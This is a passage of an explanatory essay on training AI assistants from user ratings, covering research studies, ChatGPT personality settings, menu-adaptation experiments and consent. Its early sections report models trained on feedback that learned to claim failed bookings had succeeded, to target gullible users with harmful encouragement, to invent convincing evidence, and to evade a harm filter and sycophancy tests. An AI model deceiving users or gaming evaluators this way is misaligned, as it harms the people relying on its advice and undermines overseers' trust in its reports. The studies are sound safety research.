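Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model trained on user feedback would learn harmful ways to get good ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety, and generated about 128,000 opening situations of four types. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct played the users and gave their ratings, but GPT-4o-mini gave the ratings when users asked for advice on an action.

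| Situation | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | A flight, hotel, restaurant or event, although the booking tool always failed | Hide the failure, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Help deciding whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and encourage it |
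| Political questions | A view on a political topic | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model talked to the simulated users.
2. A language model took the user's point of view and rated each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and discarded the rest.
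4. Training made replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely. The updated model then began the next round.

The training method was an iterated version of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate examples of good and bad replies, so it can use thumbs ratings without pairing them. The researchers discarded the middle of the range, so silence didn't count as success. Harmful behaviour can therefore emerge even if a company ignores silence.

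The booking assistant's users couldn't see the tool fail, and they tended to give low ratings when the assistant told them about the error. Within a few rounds, it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, or requested more details as if it hadn't tried to book yet. These tactics correspond to a lower P(noticed) in the formula. A user who believes the flight is booked gives the rating long before finding out at the airport that it isn't.

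It was unrealistic to assume that every user in the therapy conversations would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit, so Williams and colleagues divided users into two groups. The "gameable" users, whose background notes described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded this encouragement, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving the others appropriate advice.

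In further tests, where half the users were gameable, the model learned to target them even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. When the notes differed only in saying that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to target those who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility. When the opening situations were identical, so that the model could tell users apart only during the conversation, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. A stored user profile, such as ChatGPT's memories, could provide similar clues.

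Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. The researchers ran existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity on the trained models, and the scores often changed little. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

Attempts to prevent the harm partly backfired. In one, up to 75% of the training examples came from safety datasets. This did little to reduce harmful therapy advice, but it improved the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the model looked safer than it was. In another, GPT-4o-mini filtered out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was worse at recognizing. None of the four main versions of the filter was clearly best.

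The experiment can't show how common such behaviour is in real products. The researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, and their prompts determined what gameable users would reward. The booking tool failed every time, which no real one does. The error message also told the assistant not to suggest booking afterwards, so an honest assistant had little to offer. In the advice task, users who took the risky action then had a good experience, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

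The experiment shows that if some users reward harmful replies, even a fairly simple training method can find them. The researchers got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards. A more capable model might be better at recognizing which users it could mislead, though it might also be better at satisfying users honestly.

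### Do people miss more mistakes after training?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to a question about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program. The answers and programs came from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model based on judgements of similar answers and another based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

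Training made evaluators more likely to approve answers but barely made the answers more correct. The last two columns show the share of wrong answers that evaluators did not accept as correct, which is close to P(noticed) in the formula.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers not accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
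| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

After training, the question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few simple tests that evaluators tended to try. The evaluators were paid more for correct judgements and knew to look for mistakes, so ordinary users would probably miss even more of them.

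However, the question-answering results depend on a strange set-up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found in the code that the passages had been cut so short that 86–88% of the examples didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passages. So the model being trained usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and its reward could only reflect how convincing it sounded. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll still accept that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll also co-led the experiment with simulated users.

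When Chandna and colleagues reran the test with the general reward, a newer model and the full passages, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only this setting, one of three, and didn't repeat the tests on people. The programming test had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the task descriptions cut short. The critics said they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

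Wen and colleagues replied in another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that developers with less computing power commonly cut long inputs. They also said they withheld the passages from the reward model because people with little time can't check long documents either.

That second point is reasonable for the café owner, who also rates advice without checking the lease. But the study's model usually lacked the facts too, whereas an assistant could notice that 2,000 a year is very little for a café. The rerun suggests that training can favour accuracy when the model can find the right answer and the reward model can recognize it. So the original question-answering results are better evidence of what happens when neither condition holds than of what RLHF does in general.

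### Rating advice after seeing how it turns out

If users rate advice too early, a company could wait to ask for ratings until users know how the advice turned out. That takes too long for most training, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates the outcome before asking for a rating.

In their main test, a chatbot advised simulated shoppers who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shoppers couldn't. The researchers measured a shopper's real benefit as follows:

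- 0 if the shopper bought nothing
- −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid

When shoppers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training steadily raised their satisfaction while their real benefit fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. In the other version, shoppers first saw a simulation of what they had bought and whether it met their requirement. Satisfaction and real benefit then rose together, and the chatbot learned to say that no suitable television was available. Liang and colleagues also report better results for this version with real participants in an online study.

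The method works because the chatbot's claims don't affect the simulated outcome, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. But the simulation needs to include the relevant facts. A simulated first year at the café would reveal the missing 22,000 only if it used the correct rent. If the simulation used the rent from the owner's plan, it would show a profit of 15,000, and the owner would give the encouraging assistant another thumbs-up.

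### Does silence usually mean satisfaction?

A reply that draws no complaint is usually a good one. In the earlier example, 992 of the candid assistant's 1,000 replies drew no complaint, and 945 of those had no fault. For the agreeable assistant, an average of 998.5 replies drew no complaint, and 850 of those had no fault. So a company that assumed a reply was sound whenever nobody complained would be right about 95% of the time for the candid assistant and 85% for the agreeable one.

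The company learns almost nothing about a reply from the absence of a complaint. For the candid assistant, 5% of all replies are faulty, compared with 4.7% of replies that draw no complaint. For the agreeable assistant, the figures are 15% and 14.9%. The company can be right that most replies without complaints are sound and still pick the worse assistant.

Companies also use positive signals, which could in principle offset the candid assistant's extra complaints. If a company subtracts complaints from thumbs-up, the candid assistant, which gets 6.5 more complaints per 1,000 replies than the agreeable one, needs more than 6.5 extra thumbs-up to score higher. It would get enough if 7% of the users who heard an unwelcome truth gave it a thumbs-up, as long as the two assistants did equally well on other replies. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to replies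 that took their side, which suggests that the agreeable assistant is more likely to get the extra thumbs-up.

Positive signals are more useful when they don't depend on how a reply sounds to the user. If code passes a good set of tests, it probably works whether or not the programmer liked the reply. Expert annotators can reward a reply for finding the rent error. Meta and OpenAI both used other rewards alongside users' reactions, though this works only if those rewards keep enough weight.

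### When leaving tells a company something

A company might expect dissatisfied users to leave even if they never complain. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a product gets worse, customers can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Exit is often easier, because a customer doesn't have to explain anything or believe that the company will listen. But the company learns less from it, since a fall in sales doesn't show what went wrong.

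Users who haven't noticed a fault have no reason to leave because of it, so departures, like complaints, depend on the chance that users notice. But a company can count departures for months, which gives users time to discover the fault. Suppose that users of both assistants eventually notice 90% of faults, that 10% of those who notice one leave, and that another 5% of users who hear an unwelcome truth leave. If each reply goes to a different user, the candid assistant loses 9.5 users per 1,000 replies and the agreeable one loses 13.5, so the company can identify the worse assistant from departures but not from complaints.

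This result depends on users blaming the assistant. The café owner who finds the rent error in March may blame the landlord or their own spreadsheet. If only half the users who notice a fault connect it with the assistant, the candid assistant loses about 7.3 users and the agreeable one about 6.8, which reverses the ranking again. A thirty-day test would also miss anyone who took more than thirty days to notice a fault.

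Departures also mean little if users have nowhere better to go. Some stay because the assistant has a long record of their work and preferences, which they would have to build up again elsewhere. If competing assistants are sycophantic too, dissatisfied users may just switch from one to another. Hirschman warned that when every brand has the same defect, each company loses some customers but gains others from its rivals, so it is under little pressure to improve.

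An assistant that made more users dependent would lose fewer of them and might also receive fewer complaints. Hirschman thought that loyalty could be useful to a company in decline, because loyal customers stay and press it to improve. But a user who relies on an assistant for approval may stay without pressing for improvement. In a retention report, the people who consulted Claude compulsively in the study by Sharma and colleagues would look like good customers.

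Hirschman also pointed out that the customers who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and that their complaints would have been the most effective. Suppose that a tenth of the agreeable assistant's users are careful and notice 60% of its faults, while the rest notice 5%. Together they make about 1.6 complaints per 1,000 replies. If the careful users leave, the rate falls by about half, to 0.75, although the assistant hasn't improved.

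Complaints sometimes reveal problems that users leaving would not. HH, the flattering version of ChatGPT from April 2025, did well on daily return, but OpenAI withdrew it after a small, vocal group of users complained in public. Those users could recognize flattery in a screenshot, but a wrong rent figure in one person's business plan is unlikely to lead to public complaints.

A company can find such faults by checking replies that nobody complained about. Amazon did something like this with Alexa, sending a sample of requests to annotators every week. If a company checked 200 random replies from each assistant in the example, it would expect to find about 10 faults from the candid assistant and 30 from the agreeable one, a large enough difference to tell them apart. The annotators would still have to recognize the faults, and to do that for the café's plan, they would need to know roughly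 what a café pays in rent.

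## How explicit settings work and how they compare with automatic adaptation

A company has to guess what ratings and silence mean, but the café owner could tell the assistant to check the figures first. In ChatGPT's settings, users can pick a preset personality, adjust single traits such as warmth, or write custom instructions in their own words. OpenAI raised the limit on custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters in July 2026, though not for its Free and Go plans.

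OpenAI's *Customizing your ChatGPT personality* lists six presets besides the default: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Since December 2025, users have also been able to turn four traits up or down, and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the effects.

| Trait | Turned up | Turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | Kinder, more sincere and friendlier | Neutral tone, with the same length and completeness |
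| Enthusiastic | More excitement, curiosity and interest | Calmer and more objective, with the same length and completeness |
| Headers and lists | More headers, lists and tables where they help | More paragraphs |
| Emojis | Slightly more | Few in casual replies, none in informational ones |

### From the menu to the reply

Choosing a preset most likely adds text to the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's message. It doesn't retrain the model. OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers, compares ChatGPT's presets to personality instructions that developers write into such a prompt. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, a January 2026 update that made the default personality more conversational is titled "5.2 Personality System Prompt Update". Two days before that update, OpenAI fixed a bug that sometimes made ChatGPT's voice mode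 repeat a user's custom instructions aloud, which could happen only if the model had received them as text.

For the café owner, the process probably looks like this:

1. The owner picks Candid, turns warmth down and writes "Check my figures before you comment on anything else" in the custom instructions.
2. ChatGPT saves these choices with the owner's account.
3. When the owner sends the business plan, ChatGPT combines OpenAI's own instructions, some wording for Candid and for low warmth, the custom instructions, any relevant memories and the conversation so far.
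4. The model takes all of this as one long text and writes its reply a fragment at a time. Everything earlier in the text can influence each fragment.

If a user switches from Candid back to the default personality, ChatGPT leaves out the wording for Candid and the next reply changes. Since November 2025, a change of personality has applied to existing chats as well as new ones, though earlier replies in the old style stay in the conversation and may still influence the model. OpenAI can't as easily remove the effect of a thumbs-up from a model that has been trained on it.

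Other settings act more like parameters than instructions. For example, since September 2025, paying users have been able to choose how long a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning might help the model calculate the rent correctly, because it has more chances to check the arithmetic.

### When a setting conflicts with something else

OpenAI says that a saved memory that conflicts with a preset may override it or make it less noticeable. For example, if ChatGPT noted in January that a user prefers encouraging feedback, that memory could still soften its replies after the user picks the Candid preset in March. Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT creates most of its memories unprompted, so a preference it inferred can weaken a setting the user chose.

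Instructions in the chat can also override a preset. If the owner picks Candid but adds "go easy on me, it's my first business", the model has to balance the two, and OpenAI doesn't promise that either will always take priority. A preset also doesn't govern everything ChatGPT writes. A letter to the landlord should follow the owner's request and suit the situation, whatever personality the owner chose.

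OpenAI has made these conflicts somewhat easier to find. In May 2026 it began showing users which memories, past chats and custom instructions helped personalize a reply, though it warns that the list may be incomplete. Since August 2026, users can also start a temporary chat with or without their memories and custom instructions. The owner could send the plan to both kinds of chat and compare the replies. The same model can answer the same question differently each time, so a consistent difference over several attempts would be much stronger evidence than a single pair of replies.

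OpenAI's rule that a personality doesn't change ChatGPT's abilities or safety rules is sensible, because a user shouldn't be able to switch off a safety rule by choosing a sarcastic personality. But the boundary between communication and substance isn't sharp. In its guide for developers, OpenAI says that personality instructions help control an agent's decision-making style as well as the length and structure of its replies. Candid's callouts of risks and gaps also affect both what the café owner learns and how the reply sounds.

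Anthropic's Claude has a similar feature called "styles". At its launch in November 2024, users could choose a preset such as Concise or Explanatory, or upload writing samples for Claude to turn into a custom style. A custom style is partly inferred, because the software works out what the samples have in common. But the user starts the process and decides when to use the result, so custom styles are close to the Candid preset on Oppermann and colleagues' line from adaptive to adaptable systems.

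### The company can change what a setting does

The effect of a setting can change even if the user leaves it alone. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened ChatGPT's Standard and Light thinking times because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened the Extended setting by mistake and didn't restore it until 4 February, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it than before for more than three weeks.

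The intentional change is in some ways more interesting than the mistake because it shows that the behaviour behind an explicit setting can be adaptive. A user could choose Standard, but OpenAI decided what Standard meant partly by watching what users preferred. OpenAI also made the default personality warmer in August 2025 after users complained that GPT-5 was too reserved and professional.

Companies also withdraw options. In March 2026, OpenAI dropped a preset called Nerdy and moved everyone who had selected it to the default personality. Custom instructions are safer from this because the user controls the wording. But a new model may interpret the same words differently, so the assistant's behavior can still change.

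### How many people open the menu?

Usage figures for settings are scarce, and OpenAI's release notes don't give the share of users who have changed their personality preset. The best evidence from ChatGPT is about a different choice, whether to use a model that reasons before it answers.

Before GPT-5, users who wanted a reasoning model had to select one. GPT-5, released in August 2025, came with a router that decided for each message whether reasoning would help. OpenAI trained the router partly on users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand and which responses they preferred. A few days after the launch, Sam Altman posted that the share of users who used reasoning on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

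Some of that increase may have come from curiosity about a new model, and users could still ask for reasoning themselves. But before the increase, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers didn't use a reasoning model on a typical day, even though they were paying for access to better models. Some had no need to, and others may not have known what the names in the menu meant.

OpenAI later gave up the automatic approach. It removed automatic switching for Free and Go users in December 2025, saying it wanted to maximize choice, and for Plus and Pro users in September 2026, except when ChatGPT switches for safety reasons. Users now have more control, but they have to recognize a hard question before they can ask for more reasoning, and the café owner has no reason to think the plan is a hard question.

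People do make choices when a product presents them directly. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature had chosen to let it use their connected data without asking permission each time. That is far higher than the figures for reasoning models, probably because the choice comes up while people are doing something they care about, whereas a personality preset sits on a settings page. OpenAI cited the 70% as its reason for changing the default for new connections, so people who hadn't chosen started with the setting others had explicitly chosen.

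A low usage rate doesn't show that people dislike settings. Someone who leaves ChatGPT on its default may be happy with it or may never have found the menu. The company can't tell which, just as it can't tell whether a user who says nothing after a reply was satisfied.

### Choosing in advance, and instructions that fade

People who do open the menu have to predict what they will want later. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) studied such predictions in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, using four months of records from an online DVD rental service. Customers kept documentaries and other highbrow films longer than action films. They were also slightly more likely to return two films in reverse order if they had rented the more highbrow one first. This suggests that people plan to watch a documentary and then keep putting it off.

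A café owner might choose a "candid" setting with good intentions, find the replies unpleasant and turn it off a week later. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the owner's preference for candour matters more than the preference for pleasant replies. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and forward-looking selves, the forward-looking self would open the settings page. An assistant that learned from the owner's reactions would drift towards encouragement without the owner deciding to give up candour. With an explicit setting, the owner at least has to go back and change it.

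A more ordinary problem is that one setting applies to very different conversations. ChatGPT uses the chosen personality in all chats, so a user who makes it warmer during a difficult week will also get a warmer tone when asking about a lease. Instructions in a particular chat can fix this, but only if the user remembers that the setting is on.

Models can also follow an instruction less reliably as a conversation gets longer. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Kenneth Li, Tianle Liu and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots system prompts, had them talk to each other, and tested repeatedly whether they still followed the prompts. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their prompts within eight rounds. The researchers traced this to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier piece of text influences the next one. The original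 instructions received a smaller share of attention as the conversation grew.

Those models are several generations old, and OpenAI said in November 2025 that GPT-5.1 followed custom instructions and style preferences more reliably, so the eight rounds aren't a good estimate for a current assistant. But OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness in ChatGPT's study mode, which guides students with questions instead of giving them the answer. At the launch in July 2025, OpenAI said the mode ran on custom system instructions, which could make its behaviour inconsistent across conversations. The company planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it had learned what worked. A company can add this kind of setting quickly and a user can switch it off cleanly, but the model may follow it less dependably.

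### What experiments with menus found

Researchers compared automatic and user-controlled adaptation long before chat assistants existed, often with the menus of office software. *An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software* (McGrenere, Baecker and Booth, 2002) describes a field study with 20 users of Microsoft Word 2000. Word's own menus automatically hid commands that a person seldom used. The researchers' prototype let people choose the commands in a personal version of the menus and switch easily between that version and the full set. Most participants preferred the prototype. They felt more in control with it and found the software easier to navigate and learn.

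These were people's opinions of the software, so they leave open whether user-controlled menus are actually faster. Findlater and McGrenere (2004) measured speed in *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, a laboratory study with 27 participants. Each menu had four quick-access positions at the top, and the three versions differed in what filled them:

- In the static menu, the four items never changed.
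- In the adaptive menu, the software filled the positions with items that the participant had used often or recently.
- In the adaptable menu, participants chose the items themselves.

Participants were significantly faster with the static menu than with the adaptive one. Under some conditions they were about as fast with the adaptable menu as with the static one, and a majority liked the adaptable menu best. One likely reason the adaptive menu did worse is that people learn where commands are, and a menu that rearranges itself undoes that learning. A static menu works well if its designer knows which commands people will need, but this is easier to predict for a laboratory task than for the varied requests people make of an assistant.

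Not everyone prefers control. Sundar and Marathe (2010), in *Personalization versus Customization*, had people use a news website that selected stories for them automatically, let them tailor it themselves, or did neither. "Power users", people with a lot of skill and interest in technology, rated the content more highly when they could tailor the site, while other users preferred automatic selection. In another experiment, the researchers told half of the participants that the site might use their browsing information and the other half that it would not. The first group showed the same pattern as before, but in the second group it reversed, with power users favouring the automatic version.

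Expert users may object less to automatic adaptation itself than to the data collection behind it. A settings menu can satisfy the people who ask for it but do little for everyone else. The designers and engineers who build assistants are mostly power users, so they may overestimate how much other people want to adjust settings.

A control also has to work. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested YouTube's feedback buttons in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). More than 22,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting a recommended video. Mozilla randomly assigned them to groups, including four in which the button sent YouTube one of its own feedback signals and a control group in which it sent nothing. The researchers then measured how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected ones. They assessed similarity across more than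 500 million recommendations, using human judgements and a model trained on those judgements.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

Mozilla found that the most effective of YouTube's controls prevented less than half of the unwanted recommendations. "Not interested", which sounds like a clear instruction, prevented about one in nine. YouTube objected that its controls aren't meant to filter out whole topics or viewpoints. That is a fair criticism of Mozilla's measure, because someone who rejects one video about knitting may still want others. But it would also make the buttons as ambiguous as a thumbs-down on a chat reply.

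These experiments are stronger evidence for explicit control of menus than of assistants. A Word user sees at once whether the right command is there. Someone who chooses a style for an assistant can tell whether the replies are shorter or friendlier, but often not whether they are right. A better test for assistants would have the same people use one version that had learned from their ratings and another they had set up themselves, then measure how correct the advice was and how much people liked it.

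### Does turning up warmth make an assistant less accurate?

When a user turns up ChatGPT's warmth, warmer sentences can easily replace useful ones. OpenAI's examples of job interview advice show this, though they are short illustrations rather than test results. The warm version recommends strong stories, practice and curiosity about the team, while the neutral version also recommends researching the company and confirming the logistics. Users presumably expect only the tone to change, and OpenAI encourages that expectation by saying they can "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe".

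In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth makes models less accurate and more sycophantic. They had GPT-4o make the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

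The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. They also added remarks to the questions, such as that the user felt sad or believed a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
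| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks, so an extra seven points is a lot. The paper's abstract gives larger increases, of 10 to 30 points, but the averages in the table are a better guide to the typical effect.

The drop in accuracy was largest in situations like that of the café owner, who is wrong about the rent and may well be anxious about the business. Ibrahim and colleagues chose questions with clear answers, so their main results don't cover business advice, but they also report early evidence that warm models are more likely to wrongly affirm users when giving personal advice.

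Several checks suggest that warmth was responsible, rather than a side effect of the training. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which did worse on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same conversations that were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'.

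The results on standard tests affect how to read OpenAI's promise about capabilities. A warm model can correctly answer a test question about the earth's shape and still agree with a sad user who says the earth is flat. So a company can truthfully say that a setting leaves the model's abilities unchanged, even if users get more wrong answers in conversation.

ChatGPT's warmth control probably works through instructions rather than training, so the most relevant experiment is the one in which Ibrahim and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o to be warmer, without retraining them. Accuracy again tended to fall, but by less than with training and not consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops, up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated false beliefs. A user therefore can't know in advance whether prompting a model to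 be warmer will make it less accurate.

Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT's own control, and OpenAI may have done more to separate warmth from agreement. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer in August 2025, it found no increase in sycophancy over the previous personality in its internal evaluations. OpenAI also defined warmth more narrowly, as small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start", whereas the training data in the experiment included empathy and validating language. But even "Great start" is a judgement, and it would be wrong about a plan that loses 7,000 pounds.

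The cold-training experiment suggests that turning warmth down is safer than turning it up. Cold training rarely made models less accurate and sometimes made them more accurate, although the cold replies differed from the originals in more than warmth. The researchers think a model could learn to be both warm and accurate from examples of kind but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's responses.

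### The users who chose GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model whose April update had been too flattering. Many users objected, and five days after the launch OpenAI had put GPT-4o back in the menu for everyone on a paid plan. Altman said the company would watch how many people used it when deciding how long to keep it.

Users who then selected GPT-4o were making an explicit choice, and a better-informed one than most, because they had talked to GPT-4o for months and had tried its replacement. A person who turns up a warmth control has only a short description to go on. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that these users found GPT-5.2 comparatively cold and disliked its extra guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship some of them had formed with GPT-4o.

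So some people will look for an agreeable assistant in a menu, and protest if it disappears, even if no company has nudged them towards one through ratings and A/B tests. They may not all have wanted flattery. A psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez said that isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that some users could grieve for the model as they would for a friend. But users had learned from long experience how GPT-4o made them feel, which is easier to learn from a conversation than how often its advice was wrong.

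OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o and said that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may have been several times higher, since OpenAI had claimed more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025. The percentage also understates how many people would have liked GPT-4o, because free users couldn't select it and paying users had to switch from the default model.

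OpenAI offered explicit settings as a substitute. It said it had considered feedback about GPT-4o's warmth when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose the Friendly style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. These settings weren't enough for some users, perhaps because a few lines of instructions can't reproduce all the effects of the older model's training. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it available to developers, and some of its admirers used that access to try to build their own version.

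## Whether feedback, silence or a chosen setting counts as consent

Users who went back to GPT-4o picked it from a menu after months of talking to it. The café owner who clicked thumbs-up on an encouraging reply in January made no such choice, and another owner read the same reply and gave no feedback at all. In March, the company could tell either of them that its assistant is encouraging because users wanted it that way. Whether that answer is fair depends on what, if anything, they agreed to.

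### Data, behaviour and results

Suppose the company trains on the owner's conversation, and the next version of the assistant praises business plans more readily. The owner feels reassured, signs the lease and loses 7,000 pounds. The owner might have consented to the use of the data, to the change in the assistant's behaviour, or to the result, and agreeing to one doesn't mean agreeing to the others. Someone may be happy to donate a business plan for training but not want a flattering assistant, or may want encouragement but refuse to let the company keep their accounts.

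Nobody agrees to lose 7,000 pounds, but people can accept the risk of losing it, as a patient accepts the risk of complications from an operation. To accept this risk, the owner would have to know that an encouraging assistant may be more likely to fail to mention a mistake.

A company may not need permission to change its own product. A restaurant can rewrite its menu overnight, and customers who dislike the new one can eat elsewhere. The philosopher A. John Simmons offers a useful definition, quoted in *A. John Simmons on tacit consent and political obligation*: to consent is to give someone else a special right to act in "areas where only the consenter is normally free to act".

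The owner's accounts are clearly such an area. The assistant's tone mostly isn't, since the company owns the software. But whether to sign the lease is the owner's decision, and an assistant that has learned from training to win approval interferes with it if the owner takes its praise for an honest opinion. The comparison with a restaurant works for a new layout or a shorter greeting, which the owner can see, just as diners can read a new menu before they order. It doesn't work for hidden flattery, because the owner can't see that the assistant has become less candid.

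Simmons's definition also limits what an owner can consent to through a rating. If the owner's thumbs-up helps make everyone's assistant more encouraging, it affects the neighbour who can't stand encouragement. The owner has no right to agree to that on the neighbour's behalf.

### What valid consent requires

Most accounts of consent require that a person know what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, do something they intend as agreement, and be able to withdraw if the arrangement continues. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a version of each condition. Article 4(11) defines consent to the use of personal data as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of someone's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented, and must make withdrawing as easy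 as consenting. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. Britain kept the GDPR's definition of consent after leaving the EU.

According to *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, Raz, a legal philosopher, thought that people consent only if they believe three things: that their behaviour will change someone else's rights or duties, that it will do so because they act in that belief, and that observers will understand it this way. His example is a park with a notice that everyone who enters must follow certain rules. Most people go in to enjoy the park, not to take on an obligation. The rules may still bind them, but that would be because the park's managers have the authority to make rules.

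Raz counted omissions as well as actions as possible forms of consent, so silence can be consent. Ward, in *Consent and Voting*, recounts Simmons's example of a chairperson who asks whether anyone objects to moving next week's meeting from Thursday to Tuesday. If nobody speaks, everyone has agreed. Teaching notes from Pomona College explain that silence was consent in a similar case because everyone present knew how the others would understand it.

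In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) sets five conditions for treating silence as consent. The table applies them to the meeting and to a ChatGPT user who has never changed the setting that controls training.

| Condition | The meeting | The unused training setting |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear that consent is called for, and the person knows this | The chair asks a question | Only users who know about the setting know that there is anything to decide |
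| There is a definite, reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object | The chair pauses, and anyone can speak | There is no set period, and the user has to find the switch |
| It is clear when the time for objecting ends | The chair moves on | The switch covers only new conversations, and users can't tell when OpenAI trains on old ones |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Members raise a hand | It takes a few clicks |
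| Objecting doesn't have extremely bad consequences | Somebody may be annoyed | The user can go on using ChatGPT |

The training setting does well on the condition that objecting should not be too burdensome, but badly on the condition that people should know they are being asked to consent. Simmons used these conditions against the philosopher John Locke, who thought that people tacitly consent to a government even by travelling on its roads, though most travellers have never been asked to consent.

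Other philosophers are more willing to treat silence as a sign of consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats tacit consent as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can overturn. On that view, a company might presume that its silent users agree until it learns otherwise. But the presumption is hard to defend if the company never asks them, since it could easily survey a few thousand.

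In *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, Cíbik (2022) defends a version of tacit consent in which people consent to government by not actively dissenting. This would be a bad test of whether users consent to an assistant whose training counts silence as success. Such training can reduce dissent by making faults harder to notice, and the company would then be relying on consent that its own training had produced.

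### A thumbs-up

When the café owner deliberately clicks thumbs-up, they are praising one reply, not agreeing to get similar replies from then on.

If a ChatGPT user rates a reply in a chat that contains a business plan, the whole plan can be used for training, even if the user has switched training off. In Anthropic's commercial products, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is one way a customer can allow the company to train on their chats. Anthropic also handles feedback separately from the training setting in its consumer products, so users who have switched training off can't safely assume that the setting covers the chats they rate.

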